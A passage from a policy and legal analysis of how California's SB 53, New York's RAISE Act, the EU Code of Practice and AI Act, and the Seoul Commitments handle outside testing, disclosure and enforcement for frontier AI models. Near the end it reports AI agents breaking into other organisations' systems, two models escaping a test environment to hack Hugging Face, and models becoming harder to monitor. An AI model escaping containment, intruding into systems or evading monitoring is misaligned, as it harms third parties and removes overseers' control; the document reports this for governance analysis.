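California and New York give outside researchers no right of access after release and do not stop a developer from closing their accounts. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not appear to cover an evaluator who works for a university, a nonprofit or a contractor.

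Measure 8.3 of the EU Code might also help evaluators. One of its examples of a healthy risk culture is a company not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through work for the company. This could include a contractor who tested a model before release. But it is only an example of good practice, and it would not obviously cover a researcher who had never worked for the company.

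### The dispute over vetting

Researchers object that companies can punish people who find fault with their products. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says terms of service often prohibit safety research, which exposes researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for good-faith testing. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, does not include one. It is hard to know how much research the terms deter, because nobody can count the studies researchers decided not to start.

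Company-run access also lets developers choose who evaluates their models. A developer could favour researchers who study uncontroversial topics or have praised its models, and a rejected applicant who is given no reasons could not tell. Published criteria help only if they are specific, and even then they help little if the company can still reject anyone for any reason.

Developers reply that they cannot safely give powerful models to everyone who claims to be a researcher. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* points out that the capabilities defenders use to find and fix software flaws can also create new risks of misuse. The number of applications is another problem. Anthropic sometimes receives thousands in a week and says it cannot explain each rejection.

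*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, another unsigned paper on the developers' side, argued that outside assessment should be optional both before and after release, partly because there are few expert assessors. It proposed more flexible methods, including bug bounties and responsible disclosure policies. These methods can uncover ways around a model's safeguards, but they reveal little about what the model could do if the safeguards were absent.

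Vetting is easier to justify for helpful-only models than for the public version, which any paying customer can use. Protection from retaliation does not require advance vetting, because a company or court could check afterwards whether a researcher met the conditions for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes safe harbours from both legal action and account suspensions, but only for researchers who meet set conditions. It also notes that developers can use their own websites to publish testing permissions and promises not to retaliate, without waiting for legislation. A Signatory could do this by extending the Code's non-retaliation promise to anyone who meets its five conditions, while still vetting applicants for the helpful-only model.

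## What developers must disclose about outside testing

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large frontier developers to tell the public how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a single sentence may satisfy the requirement. The EU Code requires a much fuller account, but it goes to the AI Office and most of it is not made public. The Seoul Commitments call for developers to explain outside involvement but do not specify a form or deadline. The published texts on government testing do not require anyone to release the results.

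### The two clauses in the state laws

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) mentions outside evaluators in two places. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Its transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The RAISE Act repeats both clauses almost word for word.

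The framework describes a developer's general policy, and the report covers what happened with one model. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, and readers can compare the two documents. If Alder, the invented developer, promised outside tests for biological weapons in its framework and then reported none, its report would be evidence that it had not complied.

Both laws let a developer include the report in a longer document, such as a system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York requires no report from a company that only builds products on another developer's model, because that company is not a frontier developer. Outside tests of the finished product may therefore go unreported.

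### Who counts as a third party, and for which risks

Neither law defines "third party" or "third-party evaluator". But both laws define deployment as making a model available "to a third party" for use, which suggests the term covers anyone other than the developer. On that reading, a government institute, a paid contractor and a customer who tested an early version could all count as third-party evaluators.

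The state laws also have no equivalent of the EU Code's independence test. Alder could count a contractor as a third party even if the contractor earned 90% of its income from Alder, and the clause would not require Alder to mention the payments. Counting a subsidiary would be harder to defend. Both laws forbid materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and describing a subsidiary as an outside evaluator could violate that rule.

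A public benchmark that the developer ran itself, like those in xAI's card for Grok 4.5, should not count either.

The clause most naturally refers to involvement in the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, which the report must also summarise. California defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

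- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York uses the same definition, which is narrower than the EU Code's list of systemic risks. A state report would probably not need to include an outside study of mass manipulation. Arguably, it would not need to include a test of how much a model helps a human hacker either, because the cyber part of the definition covers attacks that the model carries out largely on its own.

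### How much detail is enough

Suppose Alder is choosing between three sentences for its report on Alder 5:

1. "No third-party evaluators were involved."
2. "External experts contributed to our safety assessments."
3. "A university laboratory tested a version without safeguards for biological weapons risk over 15 business days, and no outsider tested for loss of control."

A developer that truthfully states it used no outside evaluators probably complies. The California clause covers the extent of third-party involvement, which can be none, and Davis Wright Tremaine reads it as covering such involvement "(if any)". Omitting the subject probably would not comply, because the report must summarize every item on the statutory list. Readers should therefore be able to distinguish a company that used no outside evaluators from one that did not report them.

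The second sentence is weaker than it looks because it shows that outsiders took part but not to what extent. It would be true of either a one-hour phone call or a two-month study. Alder could reply that the law requires only a summary, but a regulator could reasonably argue that a summary of the extent of outsiders' involvement must give some idea of how much there was.

The third sentence goes well beyond what either law clearly requires. Neither requires a breakdown by risk or mentions evaluators' names, access, time or pay.

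The report must summarise the results of catastrophic risk assessments that the developer conducted under its framework. If an outside test was part of such an assessment, its results presumably belong in the summary. But a developer that treated the test as separate research could argue that it had to disclose only the evaluator's involvement.

Developers also have some control over when they must produce a new report. Each developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to require one. A developer that defines minor updates broadly would have to produce fewer reports.

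### Redactions and omissions

In both states, a developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

A developer could easily justify withholding an evaluator's test questions about pathogens, but usually not the evaluator's name, unless, for example, a federal law required secrecy. A non-disclosure agreement is not a listed ground for withholding information, so a developer relying on one would still have to show that the information was a trade secret or fell under another listed ground.

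A developer may seldom need to redact anything about outside testing, because the law requires only a summary, and the developer can leave an awkward detail out of a summary without indicating that it did so. The duty to explain redactions applies only to information removed from a document, so it offers little protection against a document that contained few details to begin with. The ban on misleading statements is a better safeguard, although it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

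### Where New York differs

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The report requirements are, but the framework requirements differ slightly. California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer approaches its use of third parties, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how" the developer handles that use.

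The extra words could matter for the large developers whose frameworks promise external evaluation only "as appropriate" or "when available and feasible". If nothing else in a framework explained how the company decides what is appropriate or feasible, New York would have the stronger case for demanding more detail. A company that used no outside evaluators would probably also have to explain why, because answering "none" would hardly count as a detailed description.

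New York's larger advantage is that it can add to the rules. The RAISE Act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorises it to adopt regulations. Under the Act, the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it finds that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The Act's examples include sending frameworks to the office and reporting information after a critical safety incident. Outside testing is not among them, but the list is not exhaustive.

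The office could therefore try to define "third-party evaluator" or require developers to publish each evaluator's name, access and time with the model. It would have a weaker legal basis for making outside testing itself compulsory, because this power covers reporting and publication. A developer might also argue that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them, but that reading would leave the sentence with little purpose, because it appears in a section on rulemaking.

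California's statute gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power over transparency reports. The office may designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of the state's incident reporting rules. The Department of Technology reviews three definitions each year, but "third party" is not one of them. Unlike New York's law, California's encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but it does not require them.

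### What the EU Code sends to the AI Office

A Signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report for each model. Samwald and colleagues spread the information about outside evaluation over three measures:

| Measure | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| 7.2 | Whether and how outside evaluators' input informed the decision to proceed |
| 7.3 | The access and other resources that the developer's own teams and outside evaluators received |
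| 7.3 | If the Signatory relies on the exemption for a similarly safe or safer model, how the model meets the criteria |
| 7.4 | Any available reports from the outside evaluators |
| 7.4 | Why the Signatory chose those evaluators, based on the Code's qualification criteria |
| 7.4 | If no outside evaluator took part, why an exemption applied |

The first item may be the most revealing. If evaluators reported a serious weakness and Alder launched anyway, Alder would have to explain what part their findings played in the decision. A developer could also admit that the evaluators had no influence on its decision, but it would then have to defend that decision without their support.

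Measure 7.4 requires a Signatory to provide only available evaluators' reports, and only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. An evaluator who gives feedback in a meeting may leave no report to provide. The evaluators keep control over publication, and providing a report does not imply that the Signatory endorses it. Measure 7.3 partly fills these gaps by requiring the Signatory to provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with how the tests were run and scored. The AI Office might then see an outside evaluator's results in the Signatory's words, without the evaluator's interpretation.

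The duty to explain the absence of evaluators also has a drafting problem, because it applies if "no independent external evaluator was involved". Suppose Alder hired an evaluator for cyber offence but looked for one for biological weapons and found none. On a literal reading, the duty would not apply, because one evaluator took part. The better reading is that Alder must explain the gap for biological weapons, since the duty to use outside evaluators applies to each risk separately. Under either reading, Alder would have to justify accepting the biological weapons risk, including its safety margin.

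Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release and provide them to the AI Office on request. Small and medium-sized Signatories may give less detail in the Model Report.

### The deadline and the 15-day delay

A Signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The Code sets no period for the Office to read the report first, so a developer can submit it an hour before launch and still be on time, and the Office uses it to check a decision the developer has already made.

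A Signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The Signatory must still provide, without delay, an interim report containing the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. Measure 7.5 covers material changes to the wider risk landscape, such as a new training technique.

The interim report would therefore show how evaluators' input affected the release decision, but it could omit their access, their reports and the reasons for choosing them. If Alder released Alder 5 on Monday 1 March 2027 and used the full delay, those details could arrive as late as Monday 22 March, ignoring public holidays. Until then, the Office might know that the evaluators had supported the launch but not whether they had used a helpful-only model or a public chatbot. Companies can use the same delay for updates to the report, which are otherwise due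 within five business days of final internal approval.

Signatories may redact the Model Report only where national security laws that bind them require it. Unlike the state laws, the Code does not let them redact trade secrets, because the AI Act already obliges the Office to protect confidential information. The national security exception could matter for American developers if CAISI tested a model against classified information, since US law might prevent them from sharing the results with the Office.

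### How much of this becomes public

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to publish very little about outside testing. Under Measure 10.2, a Signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures. It does not have to mention outside evaluators, and the Signatory may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken its safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

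The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the Signatory makes the first judgement. There is a good argument that publication is often necessary, because outside researchers cannot find mistakes in an assessment they have not seen. A Signatory could answer that the AI Office has the full report and can assess the risk itself. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu summarises the duty as publication "when needed to reduce risks", which is slightly narrower than the Code's wording, because the Code also requires a summary when one is necessary to assess risks.

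Developers sometimes publish more than this. The Code's examples of information for the AI Office include a model's written reasoning becoming harder for people to read. OpenAI publicly disclosed a related problem in its card for GPT-6 Astra, reporting that the model's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

For companies covered by both systems, the state laws require some public disclosure that the EU Code does not. An EU resident may learn more about whether outsiders tested an American model from a report written for California than from anything the Code requires the company to publish.

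### The Seoul Commitments and government results

The Seoul companies agree in commitment VIII, as archived by AGORA, to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public are involved in assessing the models' risks, judging whether the company's safety framework is adequate, and checking that the company follows it. The last two go further than the clause on transparency reports in the state laws, which mentions only evaluators' involvement. But the commitment sets no deadline and does not require an explanation for each model, so a company could meet it with one general statement.

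Commitment VIII does not clearly require the explanation to be public. In Commitment VII, companies expressly promise "public transparency", but only about commitments I to VI. Commitment VIII falls under a broader heading about being appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. A company might therefore claim to have met it through a private briefing, though publishing the explanation fits the purpose better.

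Commitment VII lets a company withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Commercial sensitivity alone is not enough, so on paper this test is stricter than the states' exception for trade secrets. In practice, the company judges whether this test is met, and nobody can overrule it. The company should still share the more detailed information with trusted parties such as its home government, "as appropriate".

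Government institutes do not reliably publish their test results. UK AISI publishes some of its results, and CAISI was reportedly told in June 2026 to pause its public reports. A developer's transparency report may therefore be the only public record of a CAISI test. CAISI would probably count as a third-party evaluator under both state laws, so a developer that relied on its tests for catastrophic risks should reflect them in its summary. The developer could redact the findings if national security required it.

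The table compares what each text requires. "Not required" means the text does not clearly require the item, although a company may disclose it anyway.

| Information | State transparency reports (public) | EU Model Report (AI Office) | EU summary (public, if necessary) | Seoul explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether outsiders took part | Yes | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Reason for choosing them | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required |
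| Their access and resources | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Their findings | If part of the developer's catastrophic risk assessment | Yes, subject to confidentiality for their reports | High-level results of the overall assessment | Not required |
| Reason for using none | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Effect on the release decision | Not required | Yes | Not required | Not required |

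### How developers have worded their disclosures

Documents that three developers published in 2026 show how differently companies can report outside testing. Anthropic gives the most detail. The external testing section of its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says that "the majority of evaluations" were run in-house. It also says that outsiders tested different versions of the model, such as those with and without training to refuse harmful requests, and that their input contributed to the launch decision.

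"The majority" is imprecise, since it could mean 51% or 99%. The card is much more precise about METR's work. It reproduces METR's statement, including the type of access, the 10 business days and the limits of the work. It also includes METR's suspicion that Anthropic's staff had overestimated how much an earlier model improved their productivity.

The full statement is useful because the executive summary compresses it heavily. In the summary, Anthropic says that the model's effect on the pace of its AI research is in line with current trends, and that METR's findings are consistent with Anthropic's own assessment that the risk was low. METR broadly supported the conclusion about risk, but the summary omits that it also found one result "consistent with an above-trend increase" in specific skills relevant to AI research. Anthropic had used a similar one-line summary of METR's work in its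 June card for Mythos 5.

The state laws may not require Anthropic's most detailed disclosure, which concerns the automation of AI research. That is not on the statutory list of catastrophic risks, except perhaps as a route to a model evading control. Chemical and biological weapons are on the list. Anthropic held its judgement about that risk "with some uncertainty", but the September card's executive summary does not mention outside testers for it.

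OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra names its outside evaluators, UK AISI and Apollo Research, and reports findings from both. xAI's April card for Grok 4.20 mentions outside evaluators without giving their names, time or findings.

All three approaches probably satisfy the clause on third-party evaluators, assuming it applies to each model. The xAI wording is the most open to challenge because it includes what the evaluators tested but not how much testing they did. An overview that does not mention outside evaluators, like the one in xAI's August card for Grok 4.6, would be harder to defend unless the company made the disclosure elsewhere in its report.

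In its September card, Anthropic also refers readers to a redacted August risk report and explains that the public version omits many of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research because they are sensitive. Readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot judge whether it supports Anthropic's conclusion, which rests partly on those measures.

### Public disclosure or confidential reporting

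Public disclosure lets many people check a company's claims. An evaluator can object if the company misdescribes its work, a rival can point out that it gave outsiders more time, and a journalist can compare this year's report with last year's. But readers can check only what the company chose to include. The METR example shows how much these checks depend on having the evaluator's own words, which neither state requires companies to publish.

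Companies can also use public reports to mislead. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which warns that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cites the tobacco industry's record of distorting public understanding. The group argues that without a robust requirement for third-party verification, SB 53 may be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. This is a strong objection to relying on disclosure alone, but a weaker one to the disclosure clause itself, which at least shows which companies submit to outside checks.

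Because reports to the AI Office are confidential, developers can include details that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. The Office can compare the access a company gave its own staff with the access it gave outside evaluators, ask for more samples from a suspicious test, and compare one developer's choices with another's. It also learns why a company used no outside evaluator, whereas a reader of a Californian disclosure may see only "none".

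The weakness is that the public has to trust the Office to read the reports carefully and act on them. If the Office missed a poor evaluation, outside experts would have no chance to notice it. Evaluators also may not know how a Signatory described their work, unless they supply the description of their access themselves.

Test questions, transcripts of dangerous answers and details of a model's design belong in a confidential report. Developers have much less reason to hide who tested the model, for which risks, for how many days and with what access, or who approved the published account. Anthropic and METR have already published most of these facts about Mythos 5.1. New York's new office could ask every large developer to disclose the same facts, and a company with a genuine security concern could still redact an entry and explain why.

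## Who can enforce each commitment

The European Commission has the strongest enforcement powers in the five regimes. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a company to withdraw the model and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But it enforces the AI Act rather than the EU Code, and the Act does not clearly require outside testing. In California and New York, the attorney general can seek penalties of $1 million to $3 million if a large frontier developer breaks a promise of outside testing in its published framework. No authority enforces the Seoul Commitments, and the government testing agreements are voluntary.

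### How the EU Code connects to the AI Act

If a Signatory skips an outside test that the Code requires, the Commission cannot fine it simply for breaking the Code. It would have to tie the missing test to a duty in the Act. The relevant duty is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider has signed the Code. A provider must:

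- evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record and report serious incidents
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that the Commission requests from a European standards body. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

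Signing the Code gives a company less protection than following a harmonised standard, because only the standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Suppose Alder, the invented Signatory, released a model without an outside CBRN test and qualified for no exemption. It could no longer cite the Code as proof that it had evaluated that risk properly. It could still argue that its internal tests were good enough for Article 55, which would put it in much the same position as a company that never signed.

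If the Commission fines a company, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. Presumably a company that had kept most of its commitments would pay less.

### Whether non-signatories need outside tests

Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it. Recital 114, which explains the duty in the Act's preamble, refers to testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The word "or" suggests that a company may choose between them. A recital can also only help courts interpret a law, not create a duty by itself. The Decoder reached a similar conclusion in its report on the first draft of the Code, noting that the Act did not yet provide for the external audits the draft proposed.

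One of two arguments that Meta needs outside evaluators, even though it has not signed the Code, relies on the phrase "state of the art". If the best evaluations in the industry involve outsiders, a purely internal one might fall short. But the phrase describes the protocols and tools, which a company's own staff could also use.

The stronger argument relies on the word "adequate". The Commission decides whether Meta's alternative to the Code is adequate, and it can compare that alternative with the Code. Meta would then have to explain why its internal tests give as much assurance as the outside tests its competitors commission. On the most natural reading, Meta would not have to hire an outside evaluator if it could persuade the Commission that its internal tests are good enough. The EU's Court of Justice would have the final say if they disagreed.

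According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code, and warns other companies to expect more requests for information and to supply more detail. A company that doesn't sign may therefore avoid external evaluation but spend more time defending its own tests.

### The Commission's four powers

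The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office does most of the work.

Under Article 91, the Commission may request the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. For outside testing, this could include an evaluator's contract, the dates of its access and its correspondence with the provider. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for their answers.

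Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It may do so to assess compliance when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also ask the provider to open the model to the testers, for example by giving them an API connection or the source code.

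Such a test would itself be an external evaluation, and the only one in the five regimes for which a developer is legally required to give testers access to its model. The Commission would choose the evaluators, whereas under the Code the developer chooses them. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August governs how providers must grant access and how the Commission selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

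Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measures:

1. steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU
2. measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk
3. restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

The first item leaves out Article 55, the source of the duty to evaluate models for systemic risk, so the Commission could not use that item to order more testing if Alder had done too little. It could run its own evaluation and, if the results were worrying enough, request measures to reduce the risk. Whether a further outside test would count as such a measure is debatable. The Commission could also try to negotiate, and if Alder offered binding commitments to reduce a risk, it could accept them and close the matter.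 Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to comply with a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. Because the first ground covers any relevant provision, the Commission can fine a company for breaching Article 55 even though it cannot use the first item in Article 93 to order compliance.

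Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. The consolidated text of July 2026 has no such tier, so a company that blocked an evaluation would face the same maximum as one that broke the underlying duty. A lower maximum might tempt a company to hide a poor evaluation and accept the smaller fine.

A company has the right to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before it is fined. It can then challenge any fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

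### The first requests for information

Before August 2026, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discussed risk management with providers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as "a first tool of choice" that would continue, with formal powers available where dialogue was not enough.

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

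Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests for information, but she did not name the developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave to external evaluators and how they responded to outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked about cybersecurity, physical security and monitoring after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

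The question about evaluators' access concerns the least precise part of the Code, which requires "adequate" access without defining it. The AI Office could compare the answers to learn how much access is normal in the industry and which companies give less. A developer that exaggerated the access it gave would risk a fine for supplying misleading information, even if the access was adequate.

If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request and fine the company for ignoring that one, according to Euractiv. The first round of requests was therefore fairly lenient, although an untruthful answer could still lead to a fine.

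The Commission's tone hardened in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Asked about the OpenAI incidents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

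*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to the summary of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In a speech the same day, Virkkunen confirmed, without naming the recipients, that the Office's requests covered external evaluation.

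The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and describes the Commission as still gathering information in late November. On that account, about three months of enforcement had not yet led to fines or withdrawals.

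This is not necessarily a sign of weakness. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's rules taking effect. Early cases under the Act produced no fines in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions. The comparison is encouraging, but it involves a different industry and a team with more staff and experience.

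### Two limits on EU enforcement

The outcome of the October investigation may depend on whether the Act applies to a model during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that, because of this exemption, the Act does not cover the agent incidents.

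The exemption for models "before" their placing on the market looks weaker for at least one of the models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship, Sol, was one of two models that escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If the escaped version was the released one and was available in the EU, it had already been placed on the market, even though OpenAI was testing it at the time. The Commission could also cite Article 55's requirement to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model. OpenAI could answer that this covers only the development of models that already meet the definition.

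The outcome affects whether outsiders can evaluate models that a company uses only internally. If the lawyers are right, the Commission probably cannot use Article 92 to test a model that Alder keeps for its own research. It would have a better case if Alder's staff used the model for ordinary business, such as customer accounts, because that is hardly research or prototyping. Even then, it could use Article 92 only if the other parts of the Act also applied to a model that Alder had not offered to anyone else.

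Staffing is the other limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan. If it assigned three people to each of the four main systemic risks, evaluating a single model would occupy a third of its staff for a month. The unit would also have to read Model Reports, pursue late answers and follow the incidents.

The Commission can hire independent experts, and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler. But developers draw on the same small pool of experts, some of whom may have worked for the company under investigation. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030.

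Pour Demain also joined The Future Society and CeSIA in an open letter to EU leaders in November. According to Uuk's summary, the letter called on the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. It argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims such as those about evaluation results. The second request seems more urgent for outside testing, because a 3% fine is of little use if nobody discovers that an evaluator had three days with a model instead of the four weeks the company reported.

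The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which may help. An evaluator who knows that a developer misdescribed its work might be best placed to use them, but would risk losing future contracts.

### How a promise becomes enforceable in California and New York

Neither state requires outside testing, but both require large frontier developers to follow their own published frameworks. A specific promise in a framework can therefore become a legal duty.

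Suppose Alder's framework promises that an independent evaluator will test each model for biological weapons risk before release. If Alder released a model without that test, it would break California law by failing to follow its own framework, even though the law did not require it to promise the test. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

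New York will apply the same logic from 1 January 2027. Its attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Polk. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can penalise a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to keep its registration up to date or pay its share of the office's costs, but the attorney general would handle a missing outside test.

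The framework's wording determines how much can be enforced. If Alder promised outside tests only "as appropriate", as Anthropic and Google DeepMind do in their frameworks, the attorney general would have to prove that a test was appropriate and that Alder should have known it. Companies thus have a reason to keep their promises vague, because a careful developer that promises outside tests with a named risk and a minimum number of days takes on more legal exposure than a competitor that promises almost nothing.

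Alder could also change its framework before the launch. In New York it would have to publish the new version and justify any material change. It could still drop its promise of outside testing, but the justification would be public, and customers and journalists could ask why it had done so a month before a major release.

An attorney general has to learn of a breach before acting on it. If the transparency report is too vague to reveal one, the information may have to come from inside the company. California's whistleblower protections let covered employees sue over retaliation, but New York's law has no such protections.

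New York's Act also bans all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but Davis Polk points out that it provides no enforcement of this ban. It does allow penalties when a large developer makes misleading statements about following its framework. A large developer could therefore be penalized for falsely claiming that outsiders had tested a model as its framework promised, but perhaps not for a general misleading claim about the model's safety.

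Members of the public cannot sue over a missing test in either state. Neither law has an equivalent of Article 92 that would let the state obtain access to the model and run the test the developer skipped.

### The maximum penalties for one company

Suppose Alder has annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion. Its maximum EU fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. The alternative ceiling of €15 million applies only when turnover is below €500 million, because only then does it exceed 3%. If Alder belongs to a corporate group, the 3% is based on the whole group's turnover, according to the law firm Freshfields.

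| Regime | Who can enforce it | What the enforcer would have to show | Alder's maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | European Commission, through the AI Act | Alder infringed the Act, or failed to cooperate with the Commission, intentionally or negligently | €600 million |
| SB 53 | California attorney general | Alder did not follow its framework or meet a disclosure or reporting duty | $1 million per violation |
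| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | New York attorney general | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Seoul Commitments | Nobody | — | None |
| Government testing agreements | Nobody | — | None |

For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, a $1 million penalty equals less than half an hour of sales, while the maximum EU fine equals 11 days of sales.

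The maximum state penalties rise if a court counts several violations. Suppose Alder promised separate outside tests for weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control, and skipped all three. California could seek up to $3 million, and New York up to $7 million if the second and third breaches counted as later violations. It is uncertain whether they would, since all three concern the same release. The $10 million total would still be about a sixtieth of the EU maximum, ignoring the exchange rate.

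These are maximums, and the actual penalties would probably be much lower. EU fines must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission would also have a harder case to prove than California, because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators. California could simply compare what Alder did with what it promised. The state may therefore find it easier to win a penalty for a skipped test, though the amount may be small.

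Withdrawal from the EU market could cost more than either. If a quarter of Alder's turnover came from the EU and depended on the model, a withdrawal would cost about €96 million a week and exceed the maximum fine in under seven weeks. The Commission would be reluctant to order a withdrawal over a missing test alone, because it would also hurt every European business that used the model. A withdrawal is more plausible if the untested model is also dangerous.

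### Federal pre-emption

The state penalties would disappear if Congress passed a federal law that overrode them. President Trump, who has opposed extensive state regulation of AI, issued Executive Order 14365 in December 2025, about a week before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order targeted "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and its directives included possible lawsuits against states.

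An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to persuade a court that the state law conflicted with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to pass a law. In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force and New York was preparing to apply the RAISE Act in January.

Both states' final laws focus on transparency, which may make them less attractive targets than a law that dictated how to build a model. But they apply to the largest US developers, whose competitiveness the administration says it wants to protect. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. They may be less willing to replace the state laws with a weaker federal standard, but any bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

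New York's regulator may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. This option does not cover the framework or the transparency report, so a developer could not use it to avoid its promises about outside testing.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Seoul Commitments

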